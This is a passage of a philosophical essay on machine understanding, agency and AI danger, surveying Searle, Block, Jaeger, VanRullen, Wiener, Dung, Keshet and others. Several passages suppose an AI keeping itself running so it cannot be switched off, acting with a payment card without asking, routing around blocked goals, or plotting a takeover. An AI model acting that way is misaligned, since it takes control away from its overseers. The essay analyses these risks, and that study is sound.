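Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think the limit is much lower. The neuroscientist Sam Harris regards machine superintelligence as inevitable. In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, they reply that no computer will ever match even a crow or a rabbit. They argue that every AI system is an algorithm, and every algorithm is a piece of mathematics. Mathematics can predict what they call logic systems, such as a toaster or the solar system, but not complex systems such as a brain. A brain's parts and their interactions keep changing, its behaviour depends on its surroundings and never quite repeats, and nobody can measure its starting state precisely enough to predict what it will do next. They conclude that no set of equations can capture a brain, so no computer can have its intelligence. They add that a machine will never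 develop a will, because we cannot model the will mathematically either.

At most, this shows that nobody can copy a mind by writing down its equations. But a machine can be dangerous without copying a mind, just as Deep Blue beat Kasparov without modelling him. Landgrebe and Smith allow that an algorithm can be useful when it comes close enough to some of a complex system's outputs, as in machine translation. The weather is one of their examples of a complex system, and forecasts are still good enough to plan an invasion around. Safety depends on how many of the outputs of complex systems machines can eventually approximate, and nothing in the list of properties sets a limit.

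Landgrebe and Smith also define intelligence very strictly. An intelligent act must be new to the creature that performs it and cannot come from training or trial and error. Under this definition, a machine that found a plan after a million failed attempts in a simulation would have shown no intelligence, but the plan might still work. The dangers they accept are surveillance, manipulation through social media and government "social credit" schemes, all of which involve people misusing the technology.

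In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Johannes Jaeger, who works on the philosophy of biology, uses the statistician Leonard Savage's terms to distinguish small worlds from large ones. An algorithm's small world consists of its code, its data and the computer that runs it. Every problem there has a definite starting point, a definite goal and a finite set of possible steps between them, though the search may take hopelessly long. An organism lives in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and it has to pick out what is relevant and work out what its problem is before it can solve it. An algorithm could only pick out what is relevant by searching a well-defined set of possibilities, and to draw up that set it would already need to know what was relevant. Jaeger thinks that even a bacterium avoids this problem, because evolution has equipped it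 to tell food from poison. He traces the ability to the way living things build and maintain themselves.

Jaeger made a more careful prediction than Landgrebe and Smith. He accepted that algorithms can outdo people at chess, complicated planning and long mathematical proofs. He expected them to fail at tasks that require common sense, choosing goals, coping with ambiguity or finding a new way to look at a problem.

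However, it is unclear what would count as such a failure. A stranger's rambling email becomes data when it reaches the computer, which makes it part of the small world as Jaeger defines it. An agent told to "sort out the mess with my flights" might work out which flights are meant, what the mess is and what would count as sorting it out. If Jaeger would still place that agent in a small world, then being in one does not prevent a machine from handling vague problems. If he would say that no algorithm can do this, then every agent that does it well is evidence against him.

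### A program that runs too slowly

Dennett rejected Searle's argument, but he thought a computer with the right program might still fall short of a brain if it ran too slowly. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) compares two machines that run the same program, one of them about a million times slower because it is made of beer cans and string. They compute the same answers, but only the fast one could steer a body through traffic, because the slow one could not locate an approaching lorry in time to avoid it. A machine's ability to control things depends on its speed, which its program does not determine.

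Dennett thought it possible that electronic computers would never be fast enough. He cited an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, 100,000 times faster than the parallel computers of the day. He suggested that the true figure might be higher if molecules inside each nerve cell do some of the computing, though he admitted that this idea was probably hopeless. Even so, he was willing to bet that only a living brain could control anything as quick-witted as C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*.

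This was reasonable in 1987, but it offers little safety now. A single chip of the kind AI companies buy performs around 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. Many dangerous activities also don't require quick reflexes. Someone who means to poison a reservoir can spend months planning it.

Dennett's point changes how we should think about the Chinese room. A man working through a large program by hand might need many lifetimes to answer one question about a hamburger, but Searle stipulates that he becomes quick enough. A realistic version of the room would be harmless, but only because it was slow, and a computer following the same rules at full speed would not have that limit.

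### Intelligence and consciousness as separate scales

A machine's abilities and its inner life need not grow together, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from assuming that they must. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025), a researcher at the French research agency CNRS, plots intelligence and phenomenal consciousness on separate axes. VanRullen defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. The risk of an AI system wiping out humanity in pursuit of its own goals, VanRullen argues, rises with intelligence but, to a first approximation, does not depend on consciousness.

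He asks us to imagine a magic wand that makes an existing AI system conscious but no more intelligent. The result would be a conscious being about as intelligent as a cockroach or a mouse, and it is hard to see how that could end the world. He adds that if today's systems turn out to be conscious already, we have survived that so far.

VanRullen placed the AI of late 2025 low on both axes because he thought it generalised poorly beyond its training and was not conscious. His argument that it was not conscious rests on two assumptions, which he admits are unproven. The first is that experience requires *grounding*, a learned connection between a symbol and what we can see, touch and do. A person links the word "chocolate" to other words, but also to a smell, a taste and perhaps a grandmother's kitchen. The second is that language models lack grounding, even when they are also trained on pictures,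 because language remains at the centre of the system. Bender and Koller would agree with much of this, but VanRullen draws a conclusion only about experience and leaves open whether thought or understanding needs grounding.

VanRullen allows for two exceptions to the main claim. One is that consciousness might reduce the risk by helping with alignment, the problem of giving machines goals that fit human values. A machine would presumably have to be able to feel in order to share someone's pain, so a conscious machine might spare us out of empathy and not merely because of its training. VanRullen says only that this is conceivable, and he notes that humans are conscious but have arguably been the main source of threats to their own survival.

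The other exception would increase the risk. Consciousness may help people to form concepts, monitor their own thinking and reason slowly and deliberately. VanRullen gives the name "conscious supremacy" to the hypothesis that machines cannot do these things without consciousness. If it is true, making current systems larger will at some point stop making them more capable. Companies that wanted more capable AI would then have to build conscious machines, perhaps without meaning to. The most dangerous machines would all be conscious, although the danger would still come from what they could do. VanRullen regards it as wishful thinking to suppose that both exceptions hold, in which case we might be perfectly safe because only conscious machines could destroy us and all of them would be too kind to do so.

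He also discusses mistakes about consciousness. People might harm themselves or others for the sake of a chatbot they wrongly believe is conscious. Or they might mistreat a machine that is conscious, giving an otherwise harmless system a reason to turn on them.

VanRullen's magic wand thought experiment supports less than he needs. It shows that consciousness would do little harm in a weak system, but nobody fears weak systems. Consciousness might give a very capable system new motives, such as a wish to avoid suffering, and the thought experiment does not show what would follow. His claim that a very capable system would be dangerous even if it felt nothing is better supported.

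### What happened in 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers more than 160 years old. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Six checking programs accepted it, though nobody can explain why it works. In December an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of that space within itself. Claude found an operation that does not. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes rebuilding the formal proof from scratch and running it through three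 independent checkers.

AI agents also completed software projects that would once have taken a team of engineers months. Some announcements of this kind are better supported than others. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) responds to one of them by calling for independent evaluation.

This counts against Landgrebe and Smith, who held that algorithms can reproduce only the "consistently repeating patterns" in what people do. A proof that no mathematician had found since 1859 is not a repeating pattern. The result is consistent with Jaeger's earlier claim that algorithms would be good at long proofs. Bender and Koller can point out that a machine can learn much more from a proof checker than from text, because the checker reports which attempts succeed. As for conscious supremacy, VanRullen thought reasoning was one of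 the abilities that might depend on consciousness. Either these systems became conscious in 2026, which few people believe, or reasoning at the level of the best mathematicians does not require consciousness.

The checking programs resemble Searle's room more closely than anything else in everyday use. A checker compares symbols by their shape, according to fixed rules, without any understanding of what a prime number is. Mathematicians trust it for that reason, since an attractive argument cannot mislead it. But it cannot determine whether the theorem in the file is the one people wanted. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. Go Check Yourself therefore unpacked every definition in Claude's file to make sure that it was about Hilbert spaces and not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which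 mathematicians had found counterexamples long before.

A machine that lacks understanding can therefore solve the wrong problem flawlessly. This is a limitation, but it offers little reassurance. Russell's chemical plant has the same fault. It overheats the river because nobody mentioned the river in its objective.

### Tasks that nobody can easily check

Proofs and programs are *verifiable*, meaning a computer can quickly tell a right answer from a wrong one. Other work, such as running a company or deciding which research questions are worth asking, is open-ended. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of work. They consider AI a transformative technology, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what it can do.

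In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and careers, accepts that machines are worse at tasks that are hard to check, but denies that they are improving slowly at them. He estimates that they are only a couple of years behind on these tasks. His examples include progress on a set of more than a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, where it is not obvious how to mark the answers. He argues that verifiability is a matter of degree and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. He concedes that creative writing and a sense of which research is worth doing may be improving more slowly than the rest.

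Even if Kapoor and colleagues are right and the gap keeps growing, that would not be good evidence that a lack of understanding is holding machines back. If the octopus argument is right, a machine should do worst at tasks where words have to connect with the world, but this gap depends on how easily somebody can check the result. A robot that stacks boxes handles real objects and gets clear feedback, while a literary critic deals almost entirely in words and gets very little.

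Some dangerous tasks are also easy to check. An intruder either gets into a computer network or does not, and a trading program can measure its profit. Taking over a country, by contrast, would require years of judging whom to trust and when to wait, with few chances to practise. If the chasm is real and lasting, it could hold back dangers like a takeover for a long time while doing little about those that are easy to check.

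### Block's machine

The opposite inference is just as tempting. If a machine can hold a conversation, plan a burglary and prove theorems, surely it must understand something. The philosopher Ned Block designed an imaginary machine to block this step. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), starts from the fact that people can type only so many sentences in an hour, so there is a finite number of possible hour-long typed conversations. Suppose a huge team of programmers lists all those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine then works as follows:

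1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
4. This continues until the hour is up.

The machine never gives a foolish answer, whatever the judge types. But it only looks up its answers, so Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The cleverness belongs to the programmers, who thought of every joke in advance. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who looks like a genius only until somebody notices the copying.

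Block extends the idea to a robot. Its sensors can register only a finite number of different inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of them. Such a robot would act as intelligently as a person in every situation. If the programmers had chosen to imitate a poisoner, it would poison the water supply and lie to the police without understanding anything, so dangerous behaviour does not prove understanding.

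If people wrote down all of a robot's actions beforehand, the robot would not be a distinctive threat, even on the weak reading of what makes a selection a machine's own. It would be an extraordinarily complicated weapon that its makers use in the ordinary way. A machine that works out its own response to a situation nobody foresaw would have to operate differently.

Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects the example altogether in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He argues that the way the machine uses language, rather than the process inside it, shows that it lacks intelligence.

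The machine's size is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the lesson to real computers. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, with about a hundred sentences in an hour's conversation. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he needs only a logical possibility, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. For that purpose he is right, since one possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He also suggests ways to shrink the list, such as a vocabulary of 850 words, but he admits that these only postpone the explosion. The whole point of the machine, he says, is to substitute memory for intelligence.

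A real machine cannot store a reply to every conversation. Even a language model with a trillion adjustable numbers has far too few, so it has to work out most of its replies from something much smaller and more general. Bender and Koller overlooked this possibility when they wrote that a machine without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. A machine can find regularities instead, whether or not we call the result understanding.

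Some apparent achievements still only repeat earlier work, like the chess player's. Novaknown reports that Terence Tao had tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 14 of them were already in earlier papers. But an AI could not have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there was none to copy.

Block's machine is a Chinese room with the simplest possible rule book, a list of answers. Many people probably picture something like it when they read Searle, which makes it easy to feel that nothing in the room understands. But a rule book that could carry on a conversation would have to contain, in some form, a great deal about restaurants, hamburgers and people who lose their tempers. This would not change Searle's view, since the man would understand no Chinese however rich the rules were. Block would be more impressed, because he held that a machine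 with its own general methods of learning and solving problems could be intelligent, and that the intelligence would belong to the machine rather than to its makers.

### Maps inside the machine

Whether language models have such methods depends partly on what happens inside them. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. The model learned to produce legal moves, and the researchers could read the position of the discs from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a different position, the model's next moves changed to ones that were legal in the new position, so it was evidently using the internal board to choose them.

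Researchers at Anthropic found something similar in a full-sized model in 2025. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered Austin, and an intermediate step in its processing represented Texas. When the researchers replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, the answer became Sacramento. They also found that when the model wrote rhyming verse, it often had candidate rhymes active before it began the line that would end with one of them.

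Other results show that these inner models can be patchy even when a machine performs well in familiar conditions. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported that a model they had trained on New York taxi routes gave almost perfect directions. But the street map they reconstructed from its answers included roads that could not exist, and the model's directions became much worse when they forced it to take detours.

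Bender and Koller could accept all of this, since they already allowed that a system might learn the structure of language from text, and the Othello model has never seen a disc. Searle could accept it too. If the man in the room carried out the model's calculations by hand, he would keep track of an Othello board without knowing that he was playing a game, and in Searle's view the numbers would be meaningless symbols to him. But defenders of the systems reply can now point to a particular structure, unknown to the man, that tracks the state of the game and guides the next move.

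That structure matters to the question of danger whatever we call it, because a machine needs some representation of people before it can treat them as obstacles. The Othello model shows that training can produce a working representation that nobody designed, and the taxi model shows that such a representation can be badly wrong in places nobody has checked.

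## What separates a genuine decision from a simulated one?

In 1960 two people argued in the journal *Science* about whether a machine can do anything its makers did not put into it. One of their examples was a checkers program of the kind that Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written. It scored positions by adding up weighted features, as Häggström's chess program does, and adjusted the weights based on games it had already played. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines could beat the people who had programmed them.

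Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought people could not always step in and change what a machine is doing, because they need information to do so and a fast machine may finish before anyone understands what it is doing. If a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, for example, the owner may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch their missiles. Such machines could not practise on real wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the scoring of the game differed from what the country's people wanted, the machine might make decisions that scored well but led to the country's destruction.

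Samuel replied that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from those by rules the programmer also supplied. Except for an occasional malfunction, he wrote, a machine produces only what has been put into it.

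Samuel and Wiener could both be right, because "put in" is ambiguous. Samuel put in the rules of checkers and a procedure for adjusting the weights. He did not choose the final weights or the moves that beat him. These followed from his code and the record of games, so in a sense they were already there, as theorems are in axioms. But someone can know the axioms without knowing the theorems, and Wiener's warning was about what the programmer could foresee.

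Samuel also claimed that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Many philosophers would accept neither view. *Compatibilists* hold that a person's will can be real even if it works mechanically, provided it works in the right way. They then have to say what the right way is and whether a machine could work that way too.

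Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. But he endorsed Wiener's 1952 statement that the dangers of machines come from our stupidity and not from any independent will, and he called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession". Samuel could still have accepted the whole bottle factory story, because the factory runs on a purpose that its owner gave it. The two men disagreed less about what machines might do than about whether to attribute those actions to the machines or to people.

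Philosophers and computer scientists have since proposed many conditions that a system must meet before an action or decision counts as its own. The weaker proposals require only *functional agency*, which means that the system selects actions by their expected effects on a goal and adjusts when circumstances change, whether or not it experiences anything. The stronger ones require *genuine agency*, which is functional agency plus further conditions that vary by author, such as consciousness, self-chosen goals or commitment.

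It helps to test each proposed condition for a genuine decision on the same four cases: a thermostat, a chess program that searches ahead, a language-model agent with a web browser and a payment card, and a clerk at a travel agency. The agent and the clerk must each get a customer from Leeds to Lisbon by noon on Thursday for less than £300. We can also ask what happens when a condition is missing. Sometimes the system would act differently, and sometimes only our judgement of it would change.

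### Agents without minds

Floridi told Searle that computers are no cleverer than toasters, but he still calls some of them agents. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) set three conditions for agency. An agent must respond to a stimulus by changing its state (interactivity), be able to change its state without one (autonomy), and be able to change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability).

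An ordinary thermostat responds to the temperature but does nothing unprompted and cannot change its rules. A chess program with fixed weights analyzes the position while its opponent thinks, but it would qualify only if it also learned from its games. The clerk qualifies easily, and the travel agent qualifies if it keeps notes on what went wrong and works differently next time.

The verdict also depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer chooses to look at. Someone who plays a learning program every evening sees its style change. An engineer who can also read the code that tunes the weights sees one fixed procedure throughout. So Samuel, looking at his own code, and Wiener, looking at the games, could have reached opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same concept against the idea's inventors.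 It argues that if a program's designer can see that it runs on a table of rules it cannot modify, the program is not a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible for what it does.

Floridi and Sanders do not hold the program responsible either. They separate doing evil from being to blame for it, and call their subject "mind-less morality". On their account, an observer sets a threshold on something measurable, and an agent is evil if any of its actions crosses that threshold. A hospital could set the threshold at the maximum safe dose and class a drug pump as evil if it overdoses a patient, without thinking that the pump has a mind or deserves punishment.

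Critics think these conditions are too broad. Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that the tentacles of an octopus meet all three. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier prefers a narrower definition, closer to the one philosophers of action use, in which a system is an agent only if things can be "up to" it. Both object to calling such systems agents, but the three conditions still affect what a system does. For example, a thermostat that learns when people are at home will stop heating an empty house, whereas one that cannot change its rules will heat it all winter.

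### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a rock that happens to be the right size blocks a pipe perfectly, but it is not an agent, because it would stay as it was if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit meets the definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

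Their simplest example is a mouse on an icy floor with three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and can head left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability p and slips the opposite way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability q. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, the mouse has a 0.7 chance of getting the cheese if it heads right and 0.3 if it heads left, so it should go right. Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four, making p = 0.25. The chance from heading right falls to 0.3, and the mouse does better by heading away from the cheese. A mouse that discovers this and turns round passes the test, while a clockwork mouse that always heads right fails, even though it gets just as much cheese on the original ice.

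The test is about causes, so an experimenter can run it by changing what the system's actions do, letting the system find out, and seeing whether it behaves differently. If we replace the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling unit, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does pass the test. They also say that when a program is trained by reward and then frozen, the training process is an agent but the finished program generally is not. This result fits Samuel's view, since it places the purpose of a simple machine with the people who made it.

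It helps him less with chess. In a variant called atomic chess, a capture also removes the capturing piece and most of the pieces around it. If we give the new rules to a program that searches ahead, it will stop making captures that destroy its own king. A program that had only stored a good move for each position would keep making them.

The travel agent is harder to classify. Suppose an airline changes its website so that the button for holding a fare now buys the ticket at once. An agent that reads the notice, or sees an unexpected charge, can stop pressing the button, even though its language model's parameters have not changed. The parameters fix a function from everything the model has read to what it writes next, and reading about the button changes what it writes. Someone might say that the agent still fails because this function, its policy, is frozen. But we could describe the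 clerk in the same way by treating everything she has ever seen as the input, and nobody would conclude that she cannot adapt.

This test matters a great deal for danger because a system that fails it will carry on as before when its circumstances change, so we can defeat it by changing them. A system that passes will look for another route to its goal when it finds one blocked. That ability to adapt is part of what makes a threat distinctive, and the test does not require experience or understanding.

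### Reasons and plans

The American philosopher Donald Davidson set a higher standard in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), arguing that someone acts for a reason when a desire and a belief together explain the action by causing it. The clerk books the 7.40 flight because she wants the customer to arrive on time and believes this flight will get him there. If she had hit the key by accident, the airline would have received the same booking, but she would not have made it for a reason.

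The desire and belief also have to cause the action in the right way. Davidson later described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would rid him of it, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Davidson never managed to say exactly what the right way is.

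Davidson thought that having a belief requires having many others and understanding that beliefs can be false, and that this understanding takes language. By that standard, a thermostat, the chess program and a dog have no beliefs. The travel agent produces fluent text, but that would probably not have persuaded Davidson that it has beliefs, because he tied the meaning of words to a history of dealing with objects and with other speakers.

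Some philosophers set the standard lower. Patrick Butlin argues that programs act for reasons if they represent both what each action would lead to and how good each outcome would be, because they then act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replies that philosophers have usually required more, namely mental states that belong to the system as a whole and that it can reflect on.

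The machinery that Butlin describes affects what a system does. An agent that failed to use information about departure times in pursuing its goal of arriving by noon would book the wrong flight. But if the agent already uses the information this way, whether that information is also a real belief makes no difference to the booking. Davidson requires both that the information guide the action and that it be a real belief, and only the first matters to someone who wants to know what the machine will do.

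In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman argued that beliefs and desires leave out intention, a kind of commitment that people rely on all the time. Once the clerk has settled on the 7.40 flight, she stops weighing it against the others unless something important changes. She then has new problems to solve, such as how the customer will get to the airport so early, and she rules out options that conflict with the flight, such as a dinner booking in Edinburgh the night before. People have limited time to think, and they could not coordinate with one another or with their own future selves if they constantly reopened every question.

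On this account, a system can look ahead without having a plan. A typical chess program may examine positions twenty moves away, but it searches again after each reply and will abandon the line it had preferred for an advantage of a hundredth of a pawn. The travel agent comes closer to having a plan, because it can write a list of steps that stays in the model's input and shapes what the agent does next. In the 1980s, Bratman worked with computer scientists on a design for software that would keep its plans and use them to filter its options, so he evidently thought that plans could play this role in a machine.

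Having plans in this sense clearly changes how a system behaves. An agent that forgot its intentions would be bad at burglary, and if it were booking a trip to a conference, it would hold one flight after another until the customer missed the event.

### Five scales instead of one

Dung doubts that we should look for a single line between agents and everything else, and proposes five dimensions on which systems can differ:

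- *Goal-directedness* is seeking certain states in many situations and restoring them after a disturbance.
- *Autonomy* is starting to act without someone's prompting and, at higher levels, relying on what the system has learned more than on what its designer built in.
- *Efficacy* is affecting the world without another's help.
- *Planning* is making decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
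- *Intentionality* here means acting for reasons, which at its highest level includes reflecting on those reasons and endorsing or rejecting them. This is a different use of the word from Searle's, for whom it meant being about something.

A system without any goal-directedness is not an agent, but a system that has some can score high on one dimension and low on another. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, scores very high on everything except efficacy. A language model without tools can write an excellent plan but cannot carry it out. Dung would therefore say that one system is more of an agent than another only if it is at least equal on every dimension and ahead on at least one.

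Most of the dimensions also have higher and lower levels that researchers can tell apart by experiment. Dung distinguishes *habitual control*, in which an animal has simply learned that an action is good, from *goal-directed control*, in which it works out what the action will lead to and how much it wants that outcome. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with an injection that caused sickness. When the rats next had access to the lever, without any pellets, they pressed it less. Rats acting from habit would have pressed as before, so these rats were evidently taking the value of the pellets into account.

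We could score the four cases in a similar way. The thermostat just about counts as goal-directed by this definition, since it restores a temperature, but nothing else about it suggests agency. The chess program scores well on goals and has some ability to plan, but its efficacy is limited to the game. If a customer mentions halfway through that he has become terrified of flying, a good travel agent program will look at trains instead, and so will a good clerk. The travel agent program usually waits for someone to give it a task, which limits its autonomy, though a developer can remove that limit by setting a timer to start it every morning. The clerk scores high on all five.

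Four of the scales measure what a system can do, so a low score on any of them shows in the system's behaviour. Dung is unsure how the fifth, the ability to reflect on goals and revise them, affects how dangerous a machine is. This ability may make the machine harder to predict and control, or it may make it less likely to pursue a foolish goal to a terrible end.

### What calculation leaves out

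In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished *deciding* from *choosing*. Deciding is calculation, and someone can ultimately write a program for it. Machines cannot choose, in his view, because choosing takes judgement, which draws on values and experiences that come from living a human life. He allowed that computers might reach correct verdicts in courtrooms and psychiatric clinics, but thought they would do so on grounds that no human being should accept, and that we therefore ought not to give them such work.

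Suppose the customer is travelling to her father's funeral. The cheapest route that meets her terms has two changes and a night in an airport. The clerk sees that she has been crying and suggests a direct flight that costs £20 more than her limit. No program would have done this in 1976, but a current AI agent may well do it, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text how people treat the bereaved. Weizenbaum could say that the clerk chose and the agent only decided. That difference may be important, but it doesn't change which ticket the customer gets.

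Jaeger looks for the difference in biology. A living cell makes its own proteins and fats, which fold and assemble properly only when conditions inside the cell are right. Those conditions depend on a membrane and pumps made of the same proteins and fats. Each part limits what the others can do and also helps produce them. Biologists call this self-manufacture *autopoiesis*. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it isn't autopoietic because it doesn't make its own wick. Jaeger argues that this circular organisation gives even a bacterium a goal that no one had to assign to it, which is to stay alive.

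Algorithms do not manufacture themselves as living things do. People can store a program, erase it and load it again years later, and it does no work to persist in the meantime. On Jaeger's account, its goals always come from a living agent outside it, so it "always acts on behalf of an agent, or it does not act at all". He accepts that a computer can simulate self-manufacture and that researchers have written simple programs that copy themselves. But to meet his standard, a machine would have to build its own hardware according to its own goals, which he thinks no current technology comes close to allowing. The thermostat, the chess program and the software travel agent all fail to meet this standard, while the clerk and even yeast meet it.

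That last result makes the condition a poor guide to danger, because yeast meets it by manufacturing itself, while a travel agent that can book flights does not. Jaeger expects algorithms to go on depending on people to carry their effects into the world, and considers it extremely unlikely that one will ever run free against our wishes. But people have already supplied the computers, the payment network and the aeroplane, and an agent with a payment card can use all three without asking anybody. A machine with no drive to stay alive may also keep itself running if it works out that it cannot finish the job once somebody has switched it off.

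### Sampling and commitment

The most demanding recent account is a direct response to language models. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
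4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take their actions as their own.
5. So it makes no sense to hold them morally responsible.

For the second premise, Keshet compares someone who intends to keep a promise with a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature. If the person fails, she can recognise it, and can admit or deny that the failure was hers. The thermometer is faulty, but it has no point of view from which it could have made a mistake.

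The title refers to the fourth premise. The computer usually draws each fragment of text at random from the model's probabilities, so two runs of the same request can produce two different bookings. Keshet argues that randomness does not make anyone the author of anything, which is surely right. The clerk would be no freer if she tossed a coin to choose between two flights, and random draws do not give the computer the freedom to have done otherwise.

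However, developers can turn the randomness off so that the computer always takes the likeliest fragment. The travel agent would then make the same booking every time, and it would still have compared departure times and prices. Any real selection happens while the model is calculating the probabilities, before the computer draws from them. Keshet needs the rest of the argument to show that this calculation is not choosing.

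Keshet says that the model responds to statistical patterns in language, not to reasons. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Keshet describes training as predicting human text, with no sampling involved. That fits the first stage, but in a later stage developers sample the model's own attempts at a task and adjust the model to make the successful ones more likely. Its outputs then reflect both what people tend to write and what has worked. And if we tell the travel agent that the customer uses a wheelchair, it will look for a longer connection, which is the right response to that reason. Keshet replies to compatibilists that a model does not recognise reasons *as* reasons or endorse what it does. This may be true, but if the agent already adjusts the booking correctly, it is hard to see how recognising the reason would change the booking.

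One of Keshet's examples does concern behaviour. A model may produce a firm statement that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without any attempt to reconcile the two. An agent that does this is unreliable, as a clerk would be. It lacks commitment in Bratman's sense, because it doesn't stick to anything. Developers can reduce this problem with a memory that carries over between conversations. But commitment in Keshet's sense also requires a point of view from which the promise is one's own, which a memory file would not supply.

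Keshet's conclusion is only about responsibility, which stays with the people and institutions that build and use these systems. Keshet regards rules for AI as a way of constraining how the systems behave. Neither point implies that a system without commitment is safe. Keshet's example of harm without agency is a person who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure. We still move out of the way even though we do not blame the person.

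The table below applies each account to the four cases. The last column shows what would differ if a system lacked the condition.

| Account and main condition | Thermostat | Chess program | Travel agent program | Clerk | What a lack of it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders: responds, acts unprompted, changes its rules | No | Only if it learns | Yes, if it learns from its notes | Yes | Behaviour |
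| Kenton and colleagues: adapts when its actions have new effects | Only together with its designers | Yes, if it searches using the new rules | Yes, if it finds out | Yes | Behaviour |
| Davidson: a belief and a desire cause the action | No | No | Disputed | Yes | Behaviour, if nothing else does their work; otherwise judgement |
| Bratman: keeps to plans and builds on them | No | No | Largely | Yes | Behaviour |
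| Dung: five separate scales | Barely on the first | Goals and some planning | High on several, intentionality open | High on all | Behaviour on four, unclear on the fifth |
| Weizenbaum: judgement from a human life | No | Decides only | Decides only | Chooses | Less and less behaviour, mostly judgement |
| Jaeger: makes and maintains itself | No | No | No | Yes | Jaeger says behaviour, but the evidence is weak |
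| Keshet: owns its actions as commitments | No | No | No | Yes | Judgement |

The accounts do not rank neatly from least to most demanding, since yeast satisfies Jaeger's account and would fail nearly all the others. But the conditions that the travel agent clearly fails mostly make little difference to what it does.

### Goals that come from outside

Samuel's argument about borrowed intentions is still in use. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) writes that AI systems have their "intentions" set externally and so are complex tools without agency. On this view, agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. Rehak denies that existing systems have internal representations, which is hard to reconcile with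 the Othello model's representation of the board, but that evidence doesn't answer the claim about intentions.

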